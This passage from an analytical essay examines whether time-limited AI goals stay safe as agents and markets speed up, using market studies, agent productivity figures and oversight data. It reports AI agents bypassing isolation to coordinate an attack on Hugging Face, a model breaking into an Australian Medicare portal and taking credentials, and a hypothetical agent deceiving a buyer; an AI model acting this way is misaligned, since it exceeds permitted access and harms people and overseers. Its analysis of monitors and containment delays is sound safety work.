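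This comparison bears more directly on fixed horizons than anything else in these studies. An observer who always watches for 30 seconds sees more of each cluster as the market speeds up, and may conclude that the clusters are growing. If the window instead shrinks with the market's reaction times, the observer sees no trend.

### Why R near 1 remains in dispute

A high variance can also come from changes outside the market. Suppose price changes never cause one another, but half of the windows fall on quiet days and average 10 changes, while the other half fall on turbulent days and average 30. The overall average is 20 and the variance is 120. The formula then gives an R of 0.59, although the true value is 0. A long observation period is more likely to contain both kinds of day.

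Filimonov and Sornette raised this objection in their reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. They argued that such shifts in the background rate can produce an estimate near 1 even if the events are independent, and they stood by their earlier results. Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the usual pattern of busy and quiet hours within a day, but that correction does not remove the difference between a calm week and a week of crisis.

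The two sides also disagreed about the quality of the records. An exchange may bundle messages that arrived at different moments under one timestamp. Researchers then have to spread them out artificially, and the resulting clusters can look like very fast reactions when the model is fitted. Hardiman and Bouchaud accept that this can distort the fit. They add that once the procedure excludes the spurious clusters, the critics' own calculation supports an R near 1.

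Short windows therefore tend to miss slow influences, while long ones tend to make outside changes look like influence. Hardiman and Bouchaud say that a value of 1 follows only if the Hawkes process describes markets exactly, and they think the real dynamics may well be more complicated. In their review *Hawkes processes in finance*, Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy (2015) observe that models fitted to real financial data often give values close to 1. That doesn't settle the dispute, because the same bias could affect many of those fits.

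### Which claim about speed do the records support?

Of the three claims about speed, the market records best support the claim that more of an effect falls within a fixed period, even when the total effect is unchanged. The evidence includes shorter arbitrage gaps and shorter lags between leading and following shares. Both sides of the dispute over R also support the claim, because Hardiman and colleagues agree that the influence of price changes over periods of less than half an hour has increased.

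How much this matters depends on the length of the period. Hardiman and colleagues found that the influence of a price change falls roughly as 1/t^1.15 for the first 1,000 seconds and 1/t^1.45 after that, where t is the time since the change. As an illustration, if the shortest delay fell from one second to a hundredth of a second while the total influence stayed the same, the direct effects of one price change would be divided into the following shares.

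| Period after the price change | Shortest delay of 1 second | Shortest delay of 0.01 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 0% | 57% |
| Ten minutes | 81% | 92% |
| One trading day | 96% | 98% |

A one-second horizon would have gone from excluding all of these effects to including more than half of them. A horizon of one trading day would have included nearly all of them from the start. But the table counts only the direct effects of a price change, and those effects cause others.

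With R at about 0.75, most chains die out well within a day, so faster reactions would add little to the influence a one-day horizon carries. Speed matters more if R was close to 1 all along, as Hardiman and colleagues argue, because chains may then still be running when the day ends.

The claim that the eventual effect grows depends mainly on Filimonov and Sornette's estimates. If R really rose from 0.3 to 0.75, the average chain grew from 1.4 price changes to 4. But a shorter delay can produce the same rise in the estimates, so they are weak evidence that the eventual effect grew.

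None of these studies tests whether faster markets made slow plans worthwhile. Researchers would have to follow a trader through a sequence of decisions and see whether the trader completed it sooner. The arbitrage measurements come closest, but each opportunity takes a single quick response, and competitors became faster at the same time.

Even a reliable value of R would describe only how price changes depend on one another. An investment fund that wants to sell a million shares usually divides the order into many small ones to avoid pushing the price down all at once. The resulting price changes cluster in time, and in the model they can appear to cause one another even though they all come from one decision. Filimonov and Sornette list this practice among the things their measure captures.

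The model also counts every price change equally, whatever its effects outside the exchange. A hundred changes in the futures price within a second may reflect a few programs adjusting their offers, with no effect on anyone else. A single fall in a company's share price might lead its bank to refuse a loan, and the company to close a factory months later. The first case still adds a hundred times as many events to the count, although it has far less effect.

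## How much faster do AI systems act, communicate and do research than people?

Automated traders react within milliseconds, but each program does one narrow job. The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 write messages, repair software and run experiments, work that until recently went at human speed. Their speed is harder to measure than that of automated traders. Most figures come from the companies that build the agents, and few of them timed people on the same work.

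A high rate of activity can mean that one agent works quickly or that thousands work at once. Faster agents allow longer chains of events in a day, while more agents working in parallel only add more chains.

### Seventy thousand messages in five days

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counts roughly 1,200 participating agents. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July.

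That period lasted a little over five days, so the agents sent about 570 messages an hour, or one every six seconds. Each agent sent 58 on average, or about 11 a day. The rate while an agent was running must have been higher, because many agents started only on 10 or 11 July and large groups stopped early on the 12th. Even so, 1,200 office workers would produce the same total if each sent 11 messages a day, which is an ordinary number for an office worker.

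Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages between them. If "a few hours" means four, each agent sent a message about every 12 minutes on average. By the afternoon of 11 July, less than three days after the first message, roughly 700 agents were taking part in the attack.

The newsletter readers in Iribarren and Moro's study took 1.5 days on average to forward a message, long enough for the agents to exchange about 20,000. But forwarding a newsletter isn't urgent, and colleagues working on a shared problem would answer one another much sooner. The message totals also don't show how quickly the agents react, because 570 messages in an hour could be one long chain of quick replies or hundreds of separate remarks that nobody answered.

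The messages travelled over OpenAI's systems, but the attack reached an outside company. It began on 11 July, so an agent that started on the 8th, with a goal that covered only its first 24 hours, would have gained nothing from it. An agent that started on the 11th with the same goal would have found most of the preparation already done, and the attack would have fallen well within its 24 hours. A one-day limit on each agent therefore doesn't limit a group to one-day plans, as long as new agents keep starting and can read what earlier ones left behind.

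People needed far longer to work out what had happened. A person who spent one minute on each message would need about 29 working weeks to read them all. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. They published their findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the period under investigation ended.

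### A year's programming in eleven days

Software offers a closer comparison with human work, although the human time is only an estimate. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025. The original code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days with about 64 copies of Claude running at a time. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

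The table assumes that an engineer works 1,800 hours a year and that all 64 agents ran day and night.

| | Three engineers (estimated) | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | about a year | 11 days |
| Total working time | 5,400 hours | 16,900 hours |
| Original lines translated per working hour | about 100 | about 32 |

The elapsed time fell by a factor of about 33, but each agent got through only a third as much code per hour as an engineer would have. The agents' true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the machine they shared sometimes froze for minutes. Many agents were also checking code instead of writing it. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. Most of the time saved came from running many agents around the clock.

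At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of that first draft worked, and they had to clear about 16,000 errors before the program would build. In the busiest hour they saved 695 sets of changes, or about one every five seconds. But the project's servers started only 135 rounds of tests between 8 and 14 May, or roughly one an hour. Corrections that depended on the last test result had to wait for it, so a day could contain thousands of changes but only about two dozen successive rounds of testing and repair.

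Sumner works for Anthropic and was using one of its models before release, and nobody tested his estimate by giving three engineers the same job. The task also suited AI agents unusually well, because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, so the agents could find out whether their translation worked without asking anyone. They still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

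The port is also a real example of a slow plan becoming worthwhile, which the market records could not provide. Sumner says the team could not have stopped all other work for a year, and without the new model would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. He set aside a week to test whether the model could do the port, and decided to go ahead within a few days. A one-day horizon would still have ruled out this project, but at 33 times the earlier pace, a job that once took the same three engineers a month would now fit within a day.

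The work stayed inside one company until 17 June, when Anthropic released a version of its programming tool, Claude Code, that ran on the translated code.

### What METR's "time horizon" measures

METR also publishes a widely quoted figure that it calls a model's time horizon. METR hires skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This figure doesn't measure how long the model can run, and it is unrelated to which outcomes a goal counts.

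One of the tasks is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. This takes human programmers about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A model that finished it in 20 minutes and a model that needed two days would both get credit for an eight-hour task. The time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, and two models with the same time horizon can work at very different speeds.

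Even AI companies describe the measure loosely. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that the model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours", but the 16 hours are the time people need for the tasks.

Agents usually run for much shorter stretches. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of how long Claude Code works before a person steps in. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Dividing 16 hours by 45 minutes does not show that AI is about 21 times as fast as people, because the two figures come from different tasks and different models, and many of the short stretches may simply reflect small requests.

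A fairer test gives the same problem to people and to agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one such experiment at Anthropic. Two researchers spent a week on a research problem and closed 23% of a performance gap. Nine agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, which would take just under four days if they all ran without a break. If the researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents got about four times as far with ten times as many hours, so here too much of their lead came from there being more of them and their working longer. The last part of a gap is often the hardest to close, in which case this comparison undervalues the agents. The figures are Anthropic's own, from an internal experiment.

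### From busier researchers to faster research

The speed-up looks smaller when researchers measure results instead of activity. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, although the company accepts that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a study that METR published on 5 November 2026, in which staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

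METR gave the staff estimates very little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that employees had answered informal polls without much thought, and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company as much.

METR instead looked at how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on a combined index of benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

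How much to shorten a horizon depends heavily on which estimate of the speedup is used. Suppose a designer considered 24 hours safe at the earlier pace of research and wants to allow the same amount of progress now. The staff polls imply a horizon of 2 hours. METR's central estimate implies about 12.5 hours, and its wider range implies 8 to 18.5 hours.

METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may have improved more than on other tasks, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of the result because, as Infobae reports, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it says it isn't confident in this forecast.

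### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases a week

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. If all those decisions came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds, or more than a thousand a day.

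Few human supervisors could follow even one agent at that pace for long, and nobody could follow them all. The agents made about 32 million decisions a day. If a person needed ten seconds to check each one, Anthropic would need more than 11,000 people working eight-hour shifts to check them all.

Anthropic therefore leaves the first check to software. An automated monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and blocks about one decision in 47,000, or nearly 700 a day. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 of them a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person.

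So people look at about one case for every 4.5 million decisions. The real gap is somewhat smaller, since a case can include many decisions and employees also direct agents in their daily work. But the gap still matters for whether supervisors could stop a growing chain of events in time. Anthropic's monitor can act within seconds because it is also a machine. If it misses something, the next check may come only when a person happens to look, and that delay doesn't shrink as the agents get faster.

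All of these figures are Anthropic's own and describe work inside the company. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the number of agents as "over 30,000". Neither account makes clear how many of the agents' actions affected anyone outside the company.

### Deadlines that assume a slow opponent

Software security already depends on fixed periods of time, which become less safe when attackers speed up. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maintainers and keeps it secret while they write a fix. Once the fix is public, everyone who runs the software needs time to install it, but attackers can now find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Like a wall-clock horizon, both periods protect people only if an attack takes longer.

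Suppose maintainers keep a software flaw secret for the eight weeks they need to fix it, while one rival searches the same software. If the rival has the same chance of finding the flaw each week and needs a year on average, the chance of finding it before the fix appears is about 14%. If AI reduced the average search to eight weeks, that chance would rise to about 63%, even though the maintainers took no longer to fix the flaw.

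Teams at OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Calif, worked with the help of AI on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. Scripps News' *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* reports that the teams discovered the flaws in late August 2026 and that the public learned of them on 21 October, when a fix was ready. The flaws therefore stayed secret for about eight weeks. Wiz says that a single researcher with AI did in one week what would have taken a world-class team months. That is a company's claim about its own work, and nobody had a team do the same work without AI for comparison. But if it is even roughly right, eight weeks of secrecy protects much less than it used to, because attackers can use similar models.

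Organisations had far less time to install the fix. The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026) reported that by 22 October, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline. The US National Security Agency told organisations to install the fix immediately or disconnect the affected systems, and authorities from Japan to the European Union gave similar advice. Singapore's cybersecurity agency reported widespread attempts to exploit the flaws. The head of Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, spoke of millions of attempts within a couple of days. Some sites could remain exposed for months.

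An organisation that allows itself 14 days to install a fix is safe if attacks begin on day 20, but exposed for 13 days if they begin on day 1. The officials who told organisations to disconnect their systems in effect treated any ordinary installation period as too long.

AI isn't the only reason for such speed. In December 2025, attackers began exploiting React2Shell, a severe flaw in another widely used web technology, within hours of its disclosure. *За сбоем в работе интернета 5 декабря стоит чрезвычайно серьезная проблема*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал based partly on the security site Bleeping Computer, mentions no use of AI in those attacks. Severe and well-publicised flaws also attract the fastest attackers, so these two cases are weak evidence of how long an ordinary flaw goes unexploited.

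Shorter deadlines also have drawbacks. When Cloudflare hurried to protect its customers from React2Shell, the change it made to its own systems took many websites offline for about half an hour.

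## Which slow steps still confine what can happen in a day?

Suppose a plan takes ten days: nine for writing messages, code and paperwork, and one for a bank to approve a loan. If AI does the writing 100 times as fast, it takes about 2 hours, but the bank still takes a day. The whole plan now takes about 26 hours, just over a one-day horizon.

In general, if a share p of a process becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

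1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

With p at 0.9 and k at 100, the factor is about 9. The factor can't exceed 10, however large k becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

The same arithmetic is the strongest objection to the idea that a fixed horizon weakens as AI speeds up. A chain of effects moves at the pace of its slowest necessary step. If nine out of every ten reactions take a second but the tenth has to wait an hour for a person, a day can hold about 240 reactions, compared with 86,400 if every reaction took a second. This limit applies only where the slow step is unavoidable, since any branch of the chain that bypasses the person runs at full speed.

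### More code, a few more releases

Software development shows how much a slow step can limit output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

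| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release, which still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value well below 1 means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. For example, if the standard formula for such a process gives code and human effort equal weight, 2.8 times as much code with the same human effort raises final output by 24%, and unlimited code would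 raise it by only 26%.

The gains shrink further when the software reaches users. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in most of the four large app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

However, a count of releases doesn't measure how long a single change takes to reach users, which matters more for a time horizon. A team could publish only 30% more software and still send out an urgent change within an hour.

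He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured both at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

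After the order to double output, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 22% longer from first commit to completion than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. He and colleagues treat this as a correlation because the label isn't random and developers may have used AI for harder changes. The delay is still what we would expect if the objection is right, since more work would enter the queue and each piece would wait longer for a person.

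### Adoption and physical delays

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to the whole economy. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to arrive gradually. Narayanan's slides give speed limits for each stage between an invention and its widespread use. Factories had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity, and self-driving cars took decades because they had to learn on the road. About 40% of American adults use generative AI, but it accounts for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

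Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. A long chain of causes connects a new capability to its effect on society, and people can intervene at many points along it.

This is good evidence against the idea that an entire economy will soon run at machine speed. It is weaker evidence about what one agent can do in a day, because adoption figures are averages, and an agent that has found a way into a server doesn't have to wait for other firms to reorganise. The Hugging Face attack also took place during a test, before any deployment. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on a discussion forum, objects that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

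Physical delays are harder to avoid. A container ship takes roughly a month to travel from Shanghai to Rotterdam. Builders usually test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it. Gut bacteria can divide every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, which allows 72 generations in a day. Human cells in a laboratory often need about a day to divide once. A medical trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. AI might choose better experiments, run more of them at once or replace some with simulations, but each experiment that still has to be run takes as long as before.

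An agent whose goal is money can get around some of these delays, because people pay now for things that will happen later. It could sell a cargo while the ship is still at sea and collect the payment the same afternoon. With a one-day horizon, the agent's goal covers the payment but not the delivery, so the agent has a reason to persuade the buyer that the cargo will arrive but no reason to make sure it does.

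### A hundred calls to the same four people

More messages also don't necessarily reach more people. In *Small But Slow World*, Karsai, Kivelä and colleagues (2010) analysed 306 million mobile phone calls among 4.6 million people over 120 days. They simulated news that spread in every call between someone who knew it and someone who didn't. The news took several hundred days to reach everyone. A few weeks might have been expected, since only about 12 links separated two people on average and each person took part in about one call a day.

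Repetition explains part of the delay. The average person took part in about 133 calls but had only four contacts, or about 34 calls per pair. Once a pair had shared the news, their later calls did not spread it further. People also called mostly within close groups, so the links between groups carried few calls. Calls also came in bursts, with long silences in between.

To separate these causes, the researchers shuffled the records to remove one pattern at a time. The bursts slowed the news more than the concentration of calls within groups did, and the daily cycle of busy and quiet hours made little difference. The several hundred days are the time until the last person hears the news, and most people hear it earlier.

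Karsai, Perra and Vespignani (2013), in *Time varying networks and the weakness of strong ties*, found a simple rule for how people add contacts. If someone already has n contacts, the probability that their next call goes to a new person is

p(n) = c / (n + c),

where c is a constant that differs between groups of users. With c at 1, a person with nine contacts calls someone new once in every ten calls. At that rate, 100 calls reach about 13 people and 10,000 calls reach about 140, so making 100 times as many calls reaches only about 11 times as many people.

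They then simulated a rumour that people may stop repeating once they meet others who already know it. The rumour reached about 85% of the population when callers chose partners at random, but only slightly over 60% when they tended to call the same people again.

These results don't hold for every network. *The strength of strong ties in scientific collaboration networks* (2011) found that strong ties speed up spreading among scientists because of their position in the network. *Spreading dynamics on networks* (2014) cites some studies in which bursts of activity slow spreading and others in which they speed it up.

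AI agents also don't have to share people's habits. An agent that answers the same supplier 100 times an hour extends its reach slowly, as the phone users did. But an agent can reach 100 strangers immediately by writing to each of them, or by posting once on a message board they all read.

### When software takes over the slow step

A slow step protects people only while it remains in place, and the people who wait for it have a reason to remove it. In the ten-day plan, speeding up everything except the bank's approval 100 times still left a total of 26 hours. If the bank starts using software that approves loans in 15 minutes, the plan takes 2 hours and 25 minutes, and a one-day horizon no longer excludes it.

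At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and their AI-written changes did not lead to noticeably more bug fixes within two weeks. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss faults that take longer to appear. The study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

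Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that a growing number of pull requests may lead teams to adopt AI reviewers. Between 13% and 23% of the developers surveyed already had AI write review comments without a person involved.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. The gap disappears after adjusting for how much each contributor submits, so a few very active contributors may account for most of it.

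So a designer who relies on a slow step has to know which step it is and who could remove it. For example, a firm that automates its approvals may know nothing about an agent whose time horizon depended on those approvals being slow.

### Eighty-eight days to close a portal

Some harms involve no slow step. An agent can delete a database, publish a password or copy a confidential file within seconds of gaining access. People then have to notice and repair the damage, which may be the slowest part of the process.

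In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model it did not plan to release. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that one task was to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

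Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time.

| Stage of the response | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency in charge | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
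| From the email to the portal going offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

OpenAI found the incident, possibly slightly before 12 August, while reviewing billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed a warning to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. After the weekend, the agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on the Tuesday. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in on 19 September, nine days after the email.

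The slowest step also limited this response. If Services Australia had read the email, confirmed the flaw and closed the portal instantly, the total would have fallen only from 88 days to 83, because most of the delay came before the agency knew about the flaw.

Some facts took even longer to emerge. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). But its public statement at the end of the month, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length, also apologises for the access and for how OpenAI had handled its response.

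The known damage was small. The portal held combined statistics, separate from the systems that process individual claims, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Other safeguards might have failed without making the outcome much worse, because the sensitive data was kept elsewhere, and that separation doesn't depend on how fast an agent works.

A one-day horizon on the model's goal would not have prevented the break-in. Like the customer's late complaint in the earlier fraud example, the response came too late to give such a model a reason for caution. Even an 80-day horizon would have ended before the email reached the agency.

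### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

People can also add slow steps on purpose. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated it together. Their findings, published that September, are on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

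Regulators traced the fall partly to a fund manager's program that was selling S&P 500 futures, the same kind of contract that researchers later used to estimate R. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an account of the findings in the trade publication FOW, reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Investors looking to sell, including the fund manager, together sold about 13 times as many contracts as in the same period on the previous three days.

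At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the selling pressure had eased and more buyers had appeared. The price soon began to recover, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. The earlier fall was therefore probably due in large part to other traders reacting to one another, and the pause may have interrupted those reactions.

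The five-second pause was barely long enough for a person to read a screen, but it was about 700 times as long as the typical arbitrage gap a year later. It gave programs time to reset and some people time to decide that the price was too low. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with starting the rally that restored order that day. CME Group has an interest in saying so, and nobody can test what would have happened without the pause.

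The pause covered only the futures contract. A second crisis began at about the same time in individual shares, some of which traded for a penny. The SEC and the stock exchanges later introduced trading pauses for individual shares too. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

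### Trading in batches

Such a pause begins only after something has gone wrong. Budish, Cramton and Shim, the economists who measured the arbitrage gaps between Chicago and New York, proposed a permanent delay called a frequent batch auction. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry out all matching trades at a single price.

In today's continuous markets, the first order to arrive wins, so a firm can profit from being a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals. In a batch auction, orders that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous and compete on price. With batches of a tenth of a second, that lead would matter only if news arrived in the final ten-thousandth of a second before a batch closed, which would happen about one time in a thousand.

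Batches also put a lower limit on reaction time. If every link in a chain has to wait for the next batch, a time limit again caps the number of links, however fast the machines become. But the interval that Budish and colleagues had in mind would still allow 234,000 rounds in a trading day of six and a half hours. That interval is long enough to discourage wasteful races between traders, but far too short for a person to supervise each round. Ten-minute batches would limit a chain to 144 links in a 24-hour day.

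### What a delay would cost

In the earlier example of a payment system, an agent needed 40 rounds of messages to gain control. That plan would fall outside a one-day horizon only if each round took more than 36 minutes. An honest purchase that needed 40 rounds would then also take more than a day. If every activity slowed down equally, people would lose most of what they had gained from faster AI.

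An operator could cause less disruption by delaying only large payments, new access rights or first messages to strangers. The phone records suggest that delaying first contacts might disrupt relatively little. In the earlier example, only about 140 of 10,000 calls went to someone new, so nearly 99% would go through without delay. However, an agent might still reach strangers through an existing contact, and many of its most harmful actions might involve parties it already deals with.

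Delays also limit only how many actions can happen one after another. A thousand agents that each wait ten minutes between actions can still take 144,000 actions in a day. For a delay to limit what an agent can do, every route to its goal has to include the delay. If one bank holds large transfers for a day and another sends them at once, an agent with a one-day goal has a reason to use the second bank, and so do customers in a hurry.

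The people who correct mistakes should be exempt from the delay. Holding every software update for a week would slow some attacks that spread through updates, but it would also have left websites exposed for longer after the PHP flaws became public. The futures pause was well designed in this respect because it stopped trades but let traders withdraw orders they no longer wanted.

A delay helps only if someone uses the extra time. If the Medicare portal had held every unusual request for a full day before answering, the delay would have ended about 53 days before OpenAI recorded the break-in.

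## Are the horizons of present AI agents counted in seconds or in steps?

The horizons of present AI agents are mostly counted in steps. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its behaviour, a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards once per step, however long the step lasts. As a rule of thumb, the agent's effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, beyond which rewards have little influence on it. With γ at 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, which take 100 minutes if each step lasts a minute and 100 seconds if each lasts a second.

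The boundary is soft, since rewards more than 100 steps away still carry about 37% of the total weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) places the effective horizon where half of the weight remains, which is after 69 steps when γ is 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it by how much of the weight one is willing to ignore. Ignoring 1% gives 459 steps, which, like the other figures, does not specify a duration in seconds.

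To convert between the two, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish algorithmic time, the number of steps, from physical time. If the length of a step changes by a factor δt, the discount factor has to change from γ to

γ^δt

for the horizon to stay the same in physical time. A designer who wants to keep a horizon of 100 minutes when steps shrink from a minute to a second therefore has to raise γ from 0.99 to 0.99^(1/60), or about 0.99983. If γ stays at 0.99, the horizon shrinks to 100 seconds.

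Tallec and colleagues treat this growing short-sightedness as a defect, because they want agents that perform well at any speed. A robot controller with γ at 0.99 has a horizon of about 10 seconds at 10 actions a second, but only 2 seconds at 50, which may be too short to lift a cup. For someone who wants to contain an agent, the same defect is a safeguard, because the agent's horizon in seconds automatically shrinks as it gets faster. But the developer has a strong reason to remove the safeguard by raising γ.

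Raising γ solves only part of the developer's problem. As steps get shorter, each action has less effect on the total reward, and Tallec and colleagues show that Q-learning, a common family of methods, then becomes worse at distinguishing good actions from bad ones. They had to redesign the algorithm to get similar performance over a wide range of step lengths.

### How to choose the number

A horizon has no natural length, in steps or any other unit. Hutter points out that every horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

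A moving window can also make an agent put things off for ever. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward, worth (k − 1)/k if it acts in cycle k. Acting in cycle 10 earns 0.9, and waiting until cycle 11 earns about 0.91. An agent that always looks two cycles ahead prefers to wait, and when cycle 11 arrives it prefers to wait again, so it never collects the reward. Holtman's agent, which plans N steps ahead from each new position, could also keep waiting for ever. An agent with a constant discount factor γ doesn't change its plans in this way.

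Hutter also describes horizons that grow with the agent's age. If rewards in cycle k are weighted by 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent that has run for k cycles has an effective horizon of k more cycles. An agent that has run for a day then looks about a day ahead, whether its cycles last a second or an hour. But this horizon grows without limit, so it is no use for containment.

### When the agent speeds up and when the world does

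A limit in steps and a limit in minutes can cover the same period at first and different periods later. For example, an agent might take one step a minute and deal with people and programs that also react once a minute. Its horizon is either 100 minutes or 100 steps. The table shows what each horizon contains if the agent, its surroundings or both become 60 times as fast.

| What speeds up | Horizon of 100 minutes | Horizon of 100 steps |
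|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 steps, 100 outside reactions | 100 steps, 100 outside reactions |
| Only the agent | 6,000 steps, 100 outside reactions | 100 steps, 1 or 2 outside reactions |
| Only the world | 100 steps, 6,000 outside reactions | 100 steps, 6,000 outside reactions |
| Both | 6,000 steps, 6,000 outside reactions | 100 steps, 100 outside reactions |

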